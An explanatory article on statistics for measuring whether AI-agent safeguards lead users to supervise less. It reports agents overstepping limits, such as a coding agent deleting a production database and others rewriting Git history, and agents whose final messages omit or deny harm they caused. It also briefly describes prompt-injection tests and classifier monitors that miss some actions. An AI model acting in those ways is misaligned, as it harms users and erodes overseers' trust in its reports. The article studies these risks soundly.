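# Measuring risk compensation with AI agents when severe harm is rare: sample sizes and behavioural proxies

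## What is risk compensation with AI agents, and what would a study have to measure?

Risk compensation happens when people take more risks because a safeguard makes them safer, or makes them feel safer. The textbook example is a driver who goes faster because the car has seat belts. AI agents are programs built on a language model that act on a user's behalf by searching files, writing code, using login keys and calling outside services. When an agent gains a safeguard, its users may compensate by supervising it less or giving it more access. The offset is the share of the safeguard's protection that risk compensation cancels.

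The offset is hard to measure because the harms that matter most are rare. Severe harm here means serious damage that is hard or impossible to reverse, such as leaked secrets or the loss of a production database (the live database a business runs on).

### A coding agent and a production database

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, did this in nine seconds with one call to the cloud provider Railway, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. It had been working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it hit a credentials problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* describes an access token that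 had a narrow purpose but, in practice, very broad permissions. Railway did not ask for confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume as the data. Jacobs's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reported at the time that a three-month-old copy survived and that the data added since then was permanently lost.

Several safeguards can prevent an agent from running a command like that one. One is the permission prompt, which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows by default before it runs a command or changes a file. Prompts are tedious, and users accept 93% of them, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Many agents therefore offer auto-approve, a setting that lets them act without asking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes users who turn it on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

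A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what the agent can reach, so most actions inside it need no approval. Anthropic reports that sandboxing reduces prompts by 84%, a figure that *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) repeats, but the protection depends on how well the sandbox is configured. Under classifier review, a second model rather than the user decides whether each proposed action may run. Anthropic's version, auto mode, allows file reads and edits inside the project folder without review and sends actions such as shell commands and web requests to the second model. That model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, because those might lead it to a bad decision.

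Anthropic ran this classifier on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and it let 17% through. Its catch rate, the share of dangerous proposed actions that the reviewer stops, was 83%. Anthropic calls that a substantial improvement for people who had been running with no checks, and arguably a regression for people who had been reading every action carefully. So the same classifier can make one user safer and another less safe, depending on what each did before. A developer who used to keep the agent away from the production database may also hand over the credentials once the classifier is on, and a test of the classifier alone would not detect this change.

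### Peltzman and the dispute over car safety

Keeler (1993), in *Highway Safety, Economic Behavior, and Driving Environment*, traces the idea to Lester Lave and W. E. Weber in 1970 and credits the economist Sam Peltzman with developing it more fully. Econlib lists seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns and dual brakes among the car safety features that the US government made mandatory in the mid to late 1960s. Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, argued that the engineering literature might overstate how many lives such devices would save. Drivers accept some danger to arrive sooner, and if a crash would harm them less, they have reason to accept more. In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman recalls finding that the rules caused more accidents, which tended to be less harmful, and did not change the number of driver deaths.

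*A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) rejected the assumptions, model and data behind the finding. *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States* (Robertson, 1981) then used records of 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes and found substantially fewer occupant deaths per mile under the federal standards, along with some reduction in fatal collisions with pedestrians. The pedestrian result fits poorly with Peltzman's theory, in which making drivers safer puts pedestrians at greater risk. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found that drivers did compensate somewhat, but that the engineering gains were much larger than this response. Peltzman now calls the 1975 work "primitive" and says that his critics accept the theory but dispute the size of the effect.

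Researchers still disagree about risk compensation among drivers. In *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, Maheshri and Winston (2026) report that crash tests and police crash reports put the reduction in deaths from seat belts at 40% to 60%, while studies of statewide death rates put it at about 10%. They blame the gap on methods that ignore how drivers respond. That goes too far, because a crash test covers one belted person in one collision, while a state's death rate covers everyone on the road, and Maheshri and Winston concede that the studies estimate different quantities. But they are right that police reports cannot show whether belts changed the number of crashes, since a report exists only where a crash happened. Incident reports for AI agents have the same limitation, because they too exist only where an incident happened.

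Research on face masks shows a partial offset more clearly. In *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, Aranguren, Cartaud and colleagues (2023) had experimenters, sometimes wearing a mask, ask more than 4,500 pedestrians in Paris for directions. Pedestrians stood 1 to 4 centimetres closer when the experimenter wore a mask. In a contagion model, masks still reduced the overall risk of infection, even when the team assumed that a mask only halves the risk and that people move much closer than most pedestrians did. In a companion laboratory experiment, participants whose sense of the risk did not change with the mask showed no credible change in distance. People respond to the protection they think they have, which may be more or less than their actual protection.

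Yan, Bayham and colleagues (2021) used phone location data in *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic*. Americans under mask orders spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes a day at home and went to restaurants more, but the researchers could not tell whether transmission rose or fell as a result. Anyone who studies agents through telemetry, the usage records that a product collects automatically, is also likely to find a clear shift in behaviour without being able to tell how it affected harm.

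*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) summarises a review by Hedlund (2000), which found risk compensation in some settings and not in others, depending on whether people can see the safeguard, think it works, have a motive to change their behaviour and control the situation themselves. An agent's new safety mode plausibly meets all four conditions, because the user turns it on, reads the vendor's claims for it, finds prompts annoying and can grant more access in seconds. This is an argument from analogy, however, and even a rise in delegation would not show that users are compensating, because the behaviour counts as risk compensation only if the safeguard caused it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approvals may come from fatigue or delivery pressure, and a user who stops reading prompts because there are too many of them is not showing risk compensation.

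### The harm equation

A way to keep these effects apart is to write expected severe harm as a product of four terms:

Expected severe harm = number of actions × probability that an action is dangerous × probability that a dangerous action goes uncaught × probability that the damage lasts.

Every term contributed to the harm at PocketOS. The agent was acting on live infrastructure, a broad token made an ordinary clean-up command dangerous, no confirmation step caught it, and most of the damage was lasting because the backups were on the same volume. The following example uses invented inputs, except for Anthropic's 17%. If agents take 100,000 actions and 1 in 1,000 is dangerous, there are 100 dangerous actions. If 17% of those go uncaught, 17 run, and if one in ten of those does lasting damage, the expected number of severe incidents is 1.7.

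Safeguards act on some terms directly. Users' responses can move any of them.

| Term | What a safeguard changes directly | What users may change in response |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actions | Usually little, though fewer interruptions let the agent run longer | Longer sessions, several agents at once |
| Probability of danger | Narrower tokens, a better-behaved model | Production credentials, vaguer instructions, riskier tasks |
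| Probability of going uncaught | Classifier review, confirmation steps | Auto-approve, approving without reading |
| Probability of lasting damage | Separate backups, delayed deletion | Skipping the test environment, neglecting backups |

Each probability applies only to the actions that remain after the previous term, which matters because high risks tend to occur together. Suppose an equal number of 10,000 actions come from each of two groups of users. Among the cautious users' actions, 1 in 1,000 is dangerous and 10% of the dangerous ones go uncaught. The other users give agents broad access and rarely check their work, so 3 in 1,000 actions are dangerous and 50% of those go uncaught. Multiplying the plain averages (2 in 1,000 and 30%) predicts 6 uncaught dangerous actions, but the true expected number is 0.5 + 7.5 = 8. A study has to measure the catch rate on dangerous actions, because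 careful review of harmless ones prevents no harm.

### When does extra exposure cancel a safeguard?

An action is exposed if it could reach something valuable, such as the production database. If a safeguard cuts expected severe harm per exposed action by 60%, and users respond by letting the agent take twice as many exposed actions, total expected harm is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 of what it was. The number of exposed actions would have to rise 2.5-fold to cancel the safeguard's benefit, because 0.4 × 2.5 = 1. The table gives the rate ratio, which is the harm rate per session with the safeguard divided by the rate without it. A session is one continuous stretch of work between a user and an agent.

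| Exposed actions per session | Rate ratio | Change in harm | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.4 | 60% lower | 0% |
| 1.5 times | 0.6 | 40% lower | 33% |
| 2 times | 0.8 | 20% lower | 67% |
| 2.5 times | 1.0 | None | 100% |
| 3 times | 1.2 | 20% higher | 133% |

When the offset is between 0% and 100%, it is partial and the safeguard still reduces harm. At 100% the offset is full and there is no net change in harm. Above 100% the safeguard has led to a net increase in harm. In general, for a direct cut *d* in harm per action (here 0.6) and an exposure multiple *k*, the rate ratio is (1 − *d*) × *k*, the offset is (1 − *d*)(*k* − 1)/*d*, and the break-even multiple is 1/(1 − *d*). The break-even multiple is 10 for a safeguard that cuts harm per action by 90%, and 1.25 for one that cuts it by 20%.

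These calculations assume that the additional actions are no more dangerous than the old ones. That is optimistic, because people tend to delegate the easy things first. Suppose users already delegate 100 actions, each with one unit of expected harm, and a safeguard that cuts harm per action by 60% leads them to add 100 more that are twice as dangerous. The old actions now contribute 40 units and the new ones 80. The total is 120 units, 20% more than before the safeguard, whereas it would have been 80 if the new actions were only as dangerous as the old ones.

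Extra delegation can still be sensible. Maheshri and Winston model a driver as choosing a speed by weighing progress along the road against the chance and cost of a crash, and a developer with an agent faces much the same choice. Suppose checking an action takes 50 cents' worth of the developer's time and prevents all damage, while skipping the check leads to $1 of expected damage. Checking is the better choice. If a safeguard cuts the expected damage to 40 cents, skipping becomes the better choice and saves the developer 10 cents per action, even though expected damage has risen from nothing to 40 cents. Skipping is sensible if the safety gain is real and the developer bears the loss. If the safeguard only looks protective, the expected damage from skipping is still $1. Some of the loss may also fall on people who had no say, like the PocketOS customers whose reservations vanished.

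A study that reports only harm per action would miss all of this. In the bottom row of the table, harm per action falls 60% but harm per session rises 20%. The study has to count harm over everything users do with the agent and compare it with harm among similar users who lack the safeguard. To estimate the offset, it also needs the safeguard's direct effect with behaviour held fixed. A test like Anthropic's on 52 recorded actions provides roughly that for the catch rate, but like a crash test, it can't show how people change their behaviour when they have the safeguard.

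### Chance and small counts

Even in a perfect comparison, incident counts would vary by chance. Researchers usually start with the Poisson model for rare events, which assumes that incidents occur independently and at a steady average rate. If the expected number of incidents is *λ*, the probability of seeing exactly *n* is e^(−*λ*) × *λ*^*n* / *n*!. Counts typically differ from *λ* by about √*λ*, but they vary more when one faulty tool causes several incidents at once.

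Suppose a product averages 5 severe incidents a year. A new safeguard would cut that by 60% if exposure stayed the same, but exposure doubles, so the expected count falls only to 4. The next year there are 4 incidents. Under the Poisson model, there would have been a 44% chance of 4 or fewer even if nothing had changed, so the lower count is hardly evidence of a change.

A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies. For 4 observed incidents, the interval runs from about 1.1 to 10.2, which covers both a large improvement and a doubling. Anthropic's 17% is similarly uncertain because it is based on 9 misses in 52 cases. The Wilson formula, a standard method for proportions, gives an interval of roughly 9% to 30%. That interval doesn't account for the fact that the 52 cases were hand-picked and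 may not be typical.

A result is statistically significant if data at least as extreme would be unlikely if the safeguard had no effect. The conventional cut-off is 5%. In the example, only 0 or 1 incidents would be significant. If the expected number were still 5, there would be 1 or fewer incidents 4% of the time, and 2 or fewer 12% of the time.

Power is the probability that a study finds a significant effect when an effect of a given size exists. Researchers often aim for 80%, as Aranguren and colleagues did when they chose 64 participants for their laboratory experiment. If the expected number of incidents falls to 4, the chance of seeing 0 or 1, and so the power, is 9%. If users had not changed their behaviour, the expected number would be 2 and the power still only 41%. Reaching 80% takes many more expected incidents, and therefore many more sessions. With only 2 or 4 expected incidents,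 the study would most likely find no significant effect whether or not the safeguard worked, so a non-significant result would not prove that risk compensation had cancelled the protection.

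## How often do severe incidents happen, and how well can logs count them?

A study of severe harm needs a base rate, the number of severe incidents per session in ordinary use. Estimating it requires collecting sessions in which nothing went wrong as well as those in which something did. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this for 20,574 real coding sessions and found 11 episodes of damage that was hard to reverse. Most other sources on agent accidents are collections of cases that don't include the total number of sessions.

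### 11 episodes in 20,574 sessions

The sessions come from 1,639 code repositories. Tang and colleagues collected 14,789 of the sessions, dating from September 2024 to April 2026, from files that developers had published on GitHub along with their code. The developers had made these files with SpecStory, a tool that saves conversations with a coding agent as text in the project folder. The other 5,785 sessions come from SWE-chat, a dataset of sessions whose developers agreed to public logging in early 2026. In about three-fifths of all the sessions, the developer used the agent inside a code editor. The rest were in a terminal, where people tend to delegate larger tasks.

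A language model, GPT-5.4, read each whole session and wrote a record of every breakdown, meaning a point where the agent departed from what the developer asked for or meant and the developer visibly objected. Each record had to quote the conversation. In a second pass, the model rejected records whose quotes did not support the claim, which cut 29,896 records to 16,118. The most common reason for rejection was that the agent might have done a supposedly skipped task without the log showing it. Two experts then checked 200 of the remaining records and judged 93% of them genuine. On a separate set of 30 sessions, reviewers scored the records 1.77 out of 2 for completeness, so the method seems to find most breakdowns visible in the text.

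The model also graded the damage. In 90.5% of episodes the developer lost only effort or trust, and in 8.4% the agent did easily reversible damage to code or systems. Only 11 episodes (0.07%) involved changes that were effectively permanent or would take substantial reconstruction to undo. In one, a developer wanted help with passwordless login, and the agent changed the cloud configuration in a way that replaced the user account store. The developer complained that this had destroyed existing user data and that the agent's next changes would have deleted the store again. Other agents finalised a release without confirmation, or rewrote a project's Git history and deleted uncommitted work. Five of the 11 episodes damaged external systems, compared with only 3% of the easily reversed ones.

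Eleven episodes in 20,574 sessions is 5.3 per 10,000 sessions, or about one in 1,870. This rate is calculated from the published counts because Tang and colleagues report severity only as a share of breakdowns. Under the Poisson model, the 95% interval for a count of 11 is 5.5 to 19.7, or 2.7 to 9.6 per 10,000 sessions. If two episodes fell in the same session, the share of affected sessions would be slightly lower. At this rate, a product with 10,000 sessions a year would average about five severe episodes a year, roughly the number in the earlier example where chance obscured the safeguard's effect.

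### How far to trust the rate

The interval accounts only for chance variation and assumes that episodes are independent. Breakdowns in general tend to cluster within a repository. After a session with a breakdown, the next session also had one 52% of the time, compared with 34% after a session without one. If severe episodes cluster in the same way, the interval is too narrow.

The developers also chose to log their sessions and put the logs online, and Tang and colleagues expect them to be early adopters, with private projects and company work underrepresented. Companies run more production databases than hobbyists do, so their rate of severe incidents may be higher than the one measured here, though they may also have better backups and narrower permissions. SpecStory also saves its logs in the project folder, so an agent that wiped the whole folder could delete the record of having done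 it.

The data include a breakdown only if the developer objected to it in the chat. If the developer restored a deleted file from a backup without complaining, or never noticed that it was gone, the breakdown isn't counted. The second pass rejected about 2,060 records because the agent had done something unrequested but the developer showed no dissatisfaction. Most of those actions were probably harmless, but an unnoticed deletion would have been rejected for the same reason.

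The severity labels are the weakest part. On 100 random episodes, the model's severity label matched the experts' agreed label 64% of the time, and the two experts had initially agreed on only 71%. These figures are little help in judging the labels of the 11 severe episodes, because a random 100 would contain 0.07 of them on average. If just 1% of the 1,361 episodes that the model labelled easy to reverse were really hard to reverse, there would be about 14 more severe episodes and the rate would more than double. The log did not show the outcome of about 147 other episodes.

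Tang and colleagues reran the method on 500 sessions with a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, and report that hard-to-reverse damage occurred in less than 2% of episodes. This is a weak check because 2% is about 29 times the original share.

The model's top grade also differs somewhat from severe harm. One of the 11 agents had downgraded core packages in an environment for training a model, which is much less serious than losing a production database. But a leaked key may not fit the grade, because the grade is defined by changes to the project and a leak may not change anything in it.

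The rate of severe incidents is therefore on the order of a few per 10,000 sessions for volunteers who used the agents of late 2024 to early 2026. Other tasks could have very different rates. *InfraBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage infrastructure, recorded 3 destructive file operations in 515 trials, including the deletion of live database state. That is about 58 per 10,000 trials, eleven times the rate per coding session. But these were tests rather than ordinary use, and *InfraBench* warns that its counts are not a calibrated risk rate.

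### Collections of incidents have no denominator

People who compile incident collections search for accidents, and nobody counts the uneventful sessions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 public reports of agents misusing files, 205 of them from GitHub issues. Harm is confirmed in 158 of the reports, and the rest describe demonstrated attacks or weaknesses that might allow harm. Among the incidents and demonstrated attacks with known recoverability, the damage was unrecoverable in 40% and took substantial effort to repair in another 29%.

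In the session study, by contrast, only 11 of 1,372 episodes with system damage (0.8%) were hard to reverse. Part of the gap between 0.8% and 69% comes from differences in what the studies count, since the session study includes broken builds as system damage. Much of the rest is probably due to reporting, because a developer who has lost personal files without a backup has much more reason to open an issue than one who can restore a file with one Git command.

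The problem gets worse when comparing groups within a collection. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 disclosed events. Among generative AI systems that took an action themselves, 8% of the records with approval-gated agents involved actual harm, compared with 54% of those with fully autonomous agents. This gap mostly reflects the mix of records, so it isn't good evidence that approval makes agents nearly seven times safer. Of only 25 approval-gated records, 23 are vulnerability disclosures or research demonstrations, which almost never have a victim. The other two are real-world events, and both caused harm. Of the 59 records for fully autonomous agents, 33 are real-world events, and 30 of those caused harm.

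When Kumar and colleagues gave each group in the full catalogue the same mix of disclosure types, the shares became 41% and 45%. They warn that there are too few approval-gated events to compare the groups, even after this adjustment. They disclose a conflict of interest, since their employer sells agent-security products, but warning against reading the data as proof of danger does little to serve that interest.

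Incident logs also differ in what they count. Kumar and colleagues record a malware campaign once, however many victims it has. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) is one entry in an incident monitor, but it describes a study of nearly 700 cases. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions, 18 of them from METR's own tests. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not catch or report.

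Incident collections also depend on publicity. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent system users* page includes a July 2026 case in which the investor Matt Shumer reported that an OpenAI agent had deleted most of the files in his Mac home directory. The same accident would not be in any collection if the user had told nobody.

Incident collections are much better for learning how accidents happen than how often. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) gathered 253 incident reports and rebuilt 96 of the incidents as 108 offline simulations. Nearly all the simulations have a matched control without the hazard given in the report as the cause. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's production database. According to the report, this happened because development work shared that database with the live site. In the simulation,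 current models deleted the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 with a temporary one. Across all the simulations, five current models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of sessions without it.

Those percentages estimate how often an agent causes harm when a known hazard is in its path. They aren't base rates either, and nobody knows how many ordinary sessions contain such a hazard. The number of incidents that met the study's criteria rose from 63 in 2025 to 136 in the first ten months of 2026. Riskier agents could explain the rise, but so could more use or more press attention. If the number of sessions had tripled over the same period, the number of incidents per session would have fallen.

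Of the 72 incidents that caused real-world harm, 62 involved no attacker. In those 62, the agents were carrying out their assigned tasks and missed an ordinary hazard. An analyst who searched logs only for signs of an attack would therefore miss most accidents of the kind people have reported.

### False alarms when harm is rare

A company that logs every session knows how many sessions there were, but it still has to find the severe incidents. Suppose a language model labels each session, flagging 90% of severe sessions (its sensitivity) and leaving 99.9% of other sessions unflagged (its specificity), and the rate of severe incidents is 5.3 per 10,000. The sensitivity and specificity are assumptions, since Tang and colleagues did not measure them for severe harm.

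In 100,000 sessions, about 53 are severe, and the model flags 48 of them. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 99,947, or about 100 sessions. So only about a third of the 148 flagged sessions are severe.

Now suppose severe harm doubles to 106 sessions. The model flags 95 of them and raises the same 100 false alarms, so the flagged count rises from 148 to 195, a ratio of 1.3 instead of 2. False alarms barely change when harm changes, so they dilute the difference. The measured percentage change is very close to the true change multiplied by the share of the original flags that were correct. A safeguard that cut harm by 20% would appear to cut it by about 6%.

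| Specificity | False alarms per 100,000 sessions | Share of flags that are real | Measured ratio when harm doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 999 | 5% | 1.05 |
| 99.9% | 100 | 32% | 1.3 |
| 99.99% | 10 | 83% | 1.8 |
| 99.999% | 1 | 98% | 2.0 |

Sensitivity matters less for the ratio. A model that caught only half of the severe sessions and raised no false alarms would find about 27 before the increase and 53 after it. The estimated rates would be too low, but they would still show a doubling.

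That works only if the model misses the same share of severe sessions with and without the safeguard, which might not be the case. To keep the text manageable, Tang and colleagues cut long agent messages to 5,000 characters in short sessions and to as few as 500 in very long ones. If a safeguard leads users to let agents run for longer, a method like this would give the labelling model less evidence about the sessions that risk compensation produces. A rerun of 30 sessions without the cuts found largely the same episodes (82% overlap), but 30 sessions are too few to test how the cuts affect rare episodes.

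### How people can check the labels

People can remove the false alarms by reading every flagged session, which is feasible for 148 sessions. In the example, they would confirm 48 severe sessions before the increase and 95 after it, making the doubling visible again. The readers should not know which sessions had the safeguard, in case their expectations affect their judgement. Having two people read each session independently also makes sense, because the experts in the session study often disagreed about severity.

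To estimate how many severe sessions the model missed, people have to read a random sample of the unflagged sessions. Severe sessions are so rare that this sample can easily contain none. In the example, about 5 remain among 99,852 unflagged sessions, so a sample of 2,000 has a 90% chance of missing them all. When a random sample of *n* sessions contains no severe ones, the upper 95% confidence limit on their true share is about 3/*n*. For a sample of 2,000, that limit is 0.15%, or up to 150 missed incidents, three times the number confirmed.

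Sampling most heavily where harm is most likely is more efficient. Suppose 2,000 of the unflagged sessions contain a deletion command or use production credentials. Readers check a random 1,000 of these and find 2 severe incidents. Since they checked half the group, they estimate that it contains 4. They also check 1,000 of the remaining 97,852 sessions. Each incident found there would add about 98 to the estimate, so even one would far outweigh the rest. The approach therefore depends on a search that catches nearly every way of doing damage. This is hard because, as *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* points out, an agent can delete a file with many different commands or with a line of Python.

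Sessions known to be harmful can help to test a labelling model's sensitivity. In the simulations by Wang and colleagues, ordinary code checks the files, database rows and network logs after each session to determine whether harm occurred. An analyst could give the transcripts to a labelling model and measure what share of the harmful sessions it flags. The result might overstate the model's sensitivity on real logs, which are messier.

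The model could also flag sessions more readily, but then people would have more to read. *ParanoiaEval* (2026) searched logs from 18,922 sessions for needlessly defensive work by coding agents. It kept as candidates all 6,078 passages that at least one screening model flagged. At five minutes per passage, a person would need about 500 hours to read them all.

### Harm that nobody notices

Even perfect labelling cannot recover harm that left no sign in the record. If incidents are recorded only when users notice them, recorded harm equals true harm multiplied by the share noticed.

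Users who pay less attention to an agent are less likely both to prevent harm and to notice it. This is a serious problem for any study of risk compensation, because recorded incidents can fall while actual incidents rise. As an invented example, suppose 100 severe incidents happen in a year and users notice 80% of them, so 80 are recorded. The next year the agent gains a safeguard and users supervise it less. Severe incidents rise by 30% to 130, but users notice only 60% of them, so 78 are recorded, 2.5% fewer than the year before.

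Agents often fail to alert the user to harm. In 68% of the file-damage reports where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. Wang and colleagues found that the agent's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash and in 18 of 49 with GPT-5.6-luna. A user who reads only the final message would miss many of these incidents. In the session study, 91% of the breakdowns with a visible resolution required the developer to push back, and agents corrected themselves in only 3%.

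We do not know how much severe harm goes unnoticed in real use. In the file-damage reports that made clear whether users noticed the harm, 83% of users noticed it immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% remained unaware. The true share of unaware users could be much higher, because users who never discover the harm cannot report it. Security researchers reported the cases in that 8%, which typically involved the silent theft of login details.

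One pattern in the session study may reflect the noticing problem. Breakdowns, which by definition require an objection, were 2.6 times as frequent per turn in editor sessions as in terminal sessions. Yet when an agent damaged a system, the damage was external in 7.8% of terminal cases and 1.6% of editor cases. The published percentages also imply that 6 of the 11 severe episodes happened in terminals, which account for two-fifths of the sessions, although that excess could easily be chance. Terminal users may have been watching less closely, but they also used different agents for different tasks, so we can't tell from this comparison whether inattention explains the pattern.

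The bias can also run in the other direction. If a safeguard came with a list of every file the agent had deleted, users would notice more losses, and recorded harm could rise while true harm fell.

The best protection is to measure harm without relying on anyone to notice it. A company could compare its databases and files with copies made before the session, and scan public repositories for leaked keys. It should follow sessions with and without the safeguard for the same length of time, since some losses surface late. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers and companies that deploy agents keep information such as activity logs and details of the tools an agent uses, so investigators can request it after an incident.

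Some of this is possible with public data. GitHub displays the session logs of cloud-based coding agents on public repositories, and *AgentLogs* (2026) collects them without asking developers to volunteer. The logs contain each tool call with its result, so an analyst could look for destructive commands that nobody complained about. But they cover only public repositories, so they would not include an accident like the one at PocketOS unless the agent's session were public.

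## How many sessions are needed to detect a change in severe harm?

Early tests of a safeguard often end without a severe incident. This result puts an upper limit on the true rate of harm, but the limit is high if the test was short.

### What zero incidents can show

Suppose each session has the same probability *p* of a severe incident, independently of the others. The probability of seeing none in *n* sessions is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which for small *p* is almost exactly e^(−*np*). If no incidents occur, the upper 95% confidence limit on *p* is the value at which that result would have a 5% chance. Solving e^(−*np*) = 0.05 gives *np* ≈ 3.0, so the limit is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

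The session study found 11 severe episodes in 20,574 sessions. At that base rate, a team that tries an agent for 1,000 sessions has a 59% chance of seeing no severe episodes. If it saw none, the upper limit on its rate would be 3 per 1,000 sessions, almost six times the base rate. The team would need about 5,600 sessions without a severe episode to show that its rate is no higher than the base rate.

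*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Traffic crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in the United States in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Kalra and Paddock treat this distance as a minimum because real fleets have crashes. They calculate that a fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles to show with 80% power that its death rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers.

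Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has now driven almost 275 million miles. It reports more than 270 million up to the end of June 2026. The table covers the first 220.6 million, up to March, and its approximate counts come from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes.

| Crashes involving | Expected at human drivers' rate | Waymo's count | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
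| Any reported injury | 863 | 156 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag deployment | 371 | 66 | 82% fewer |
| A serious injury or death | 50 | 3 | 94% fewer |

The company reported these figures about its own cars, but independent researchers have found a similar pattern. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) examined 64 driverless Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles. It found that the cars had 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. In Austin, where the sample was small, they had 4% more crashes.

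Neither analysis can show whether the cars reduce deaths. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries, and at the 2013 national rate only about three deaths would be expected in 270 million miles. That rate is a rough yardstick because it includes motorcycles and every kind of road. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit them. Waymo's crash rates include crashes regardless of fault, and counting this death in the same way raises the mileage required from 275 million to about 435 million.

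In Atlanta alone, Waymo had no crashes with serious or fatal injuries, while human drivers would be expected to have about 1.2 over the same distance. Cars as dangerous as human drivers would have a 30% chance of having no such crashes over that distance. Yet the reductions in injury crashes and airbag deployments in Atlanta were statistically significant, because those crashes are much more common.

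### Zero successes in 720 attacks

The rule of three also assumes that the trials are independent, which matters for a result on prompt injection in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page, to make the agent act against the user's wishes. Anthropic hired the company Trajectory Labs, which tested agents ten times on each of 72 such scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. With auto mode on, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models.

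If the 720 attempts were independent, the upper limit on the success rate would be 3/720, or 0.4%. But ten runs of one scenario use the same trick and may all fail for the same reason. If the ten runs always had the same outcome, there would effectively be only 72 trials, and the limit would be about 4%. The right figure probably lies between the two, but nobody can estimate it from these results because, with no successes, there is no way to tell how alike the runs are.

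The result is also weak evidence that auto mode made the difference. When the testers switched off permission checks altogether, attacks on the Claude models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. At that rate, 720 attempts would produce an average of 0.65 successes, with a 52% chance of none. The same test was much more informative about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because its baseline rate was higher. Attacks on it succeeded 19% of the time with full access (about 137 in 720) and 5.8% of the time under OpenAI's automatic review (about 42 in 720).

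All these percentages are rates per attack. To turn them into severe incidents per session, an analyst would need to know how often ordinary sessions contain an attack.

### Comparing two groups

Suppose a study compares users who have the safeguard with similar users who lack it, and each group contributes *n* sessions. Severe incidents occur at rate *p* without the safeguard and *R* × *p* with it, so *R* is the rate ratio. The required number of sessions follows in four steps:

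1. The expected counts are *np* and *Rnp*, so the expected gap between them is *np*(*R* − 1).
2. Under the Poisson model the variance of each count equals its mean. The variance of the gap is the sum of the two, so its standard deviation is √(*np*(1 + *R*)).
3. In a two-sided 5% test, the gap is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard deviations. For 80% power the expected gap must be a further 0.84 standard deviations above that threshold, which makes 2.80 in total.
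4. Setting *np*(*R* − 1) equal to 2.80 × √(*np*(1 + *R*)) and solving for *n* gives the formula:

Sessions per group = 7.85 × (1 + *R*) / (*p* × (*R* − 1)²)

The 7.85 comes from squaring the unrounded value of 2.80. The next table applies the formula to the session study's base rate and then to harm 100 times rarer. The results are illustrative because they assume that sessions are independent and that incidents are detected perfectly.

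| True rate ratio | Sessions per group | Expected incidents, without and with the safeguard | Sessions per group if harm is 100 times rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44,000 | 24 and 47 | 4.4 million |
| 1.5 | 147,000 | 79 and 118 | 14.7 million |
| 1.2 | 807,000 | 432 and 518 | 81 million |
| 1.1 | 3.1 million | 1,648 and 1,813 | 308 million |

The number of incidents a study needs depends only on the rate ratio. It takes about 70 incidents to detect a doubling and 950 to detect a 20% increase. If the harm is rarer, the study needs proportionally more sessions to collect the same number of incidents. Halving the increase to detect roughly quadruples the number of sessions, because (*R* − 1) is squared.

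A product with 10,000 sessions a year would need almost nine years to detect a doubling in the rate of severe harm and about 160 years to detect a 20% increase. A vendor with a million sessions a week could detect the 20% increase in less than two weeks, but it would still have to find and confirm about 950 incidents. The base rate's 95% interval runs from 2.7 to 9.6 per 10,000, and detecting a doubling would take about 87,000 sessions per group at the low end and 25,000 at the high end.

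The formula also works for reductions in harm. For the earlier safeguard that cuts harm per action by 60%, the study needs 57,000 sessions per group if users do not change their behaviour (*R* = 0.4) and 661,000 if they double their exposure (*R* = 0.8). If a company planned for 57,000 because it expected no change in behaviour, but users doubled their exposure, its study would have only 13% power.

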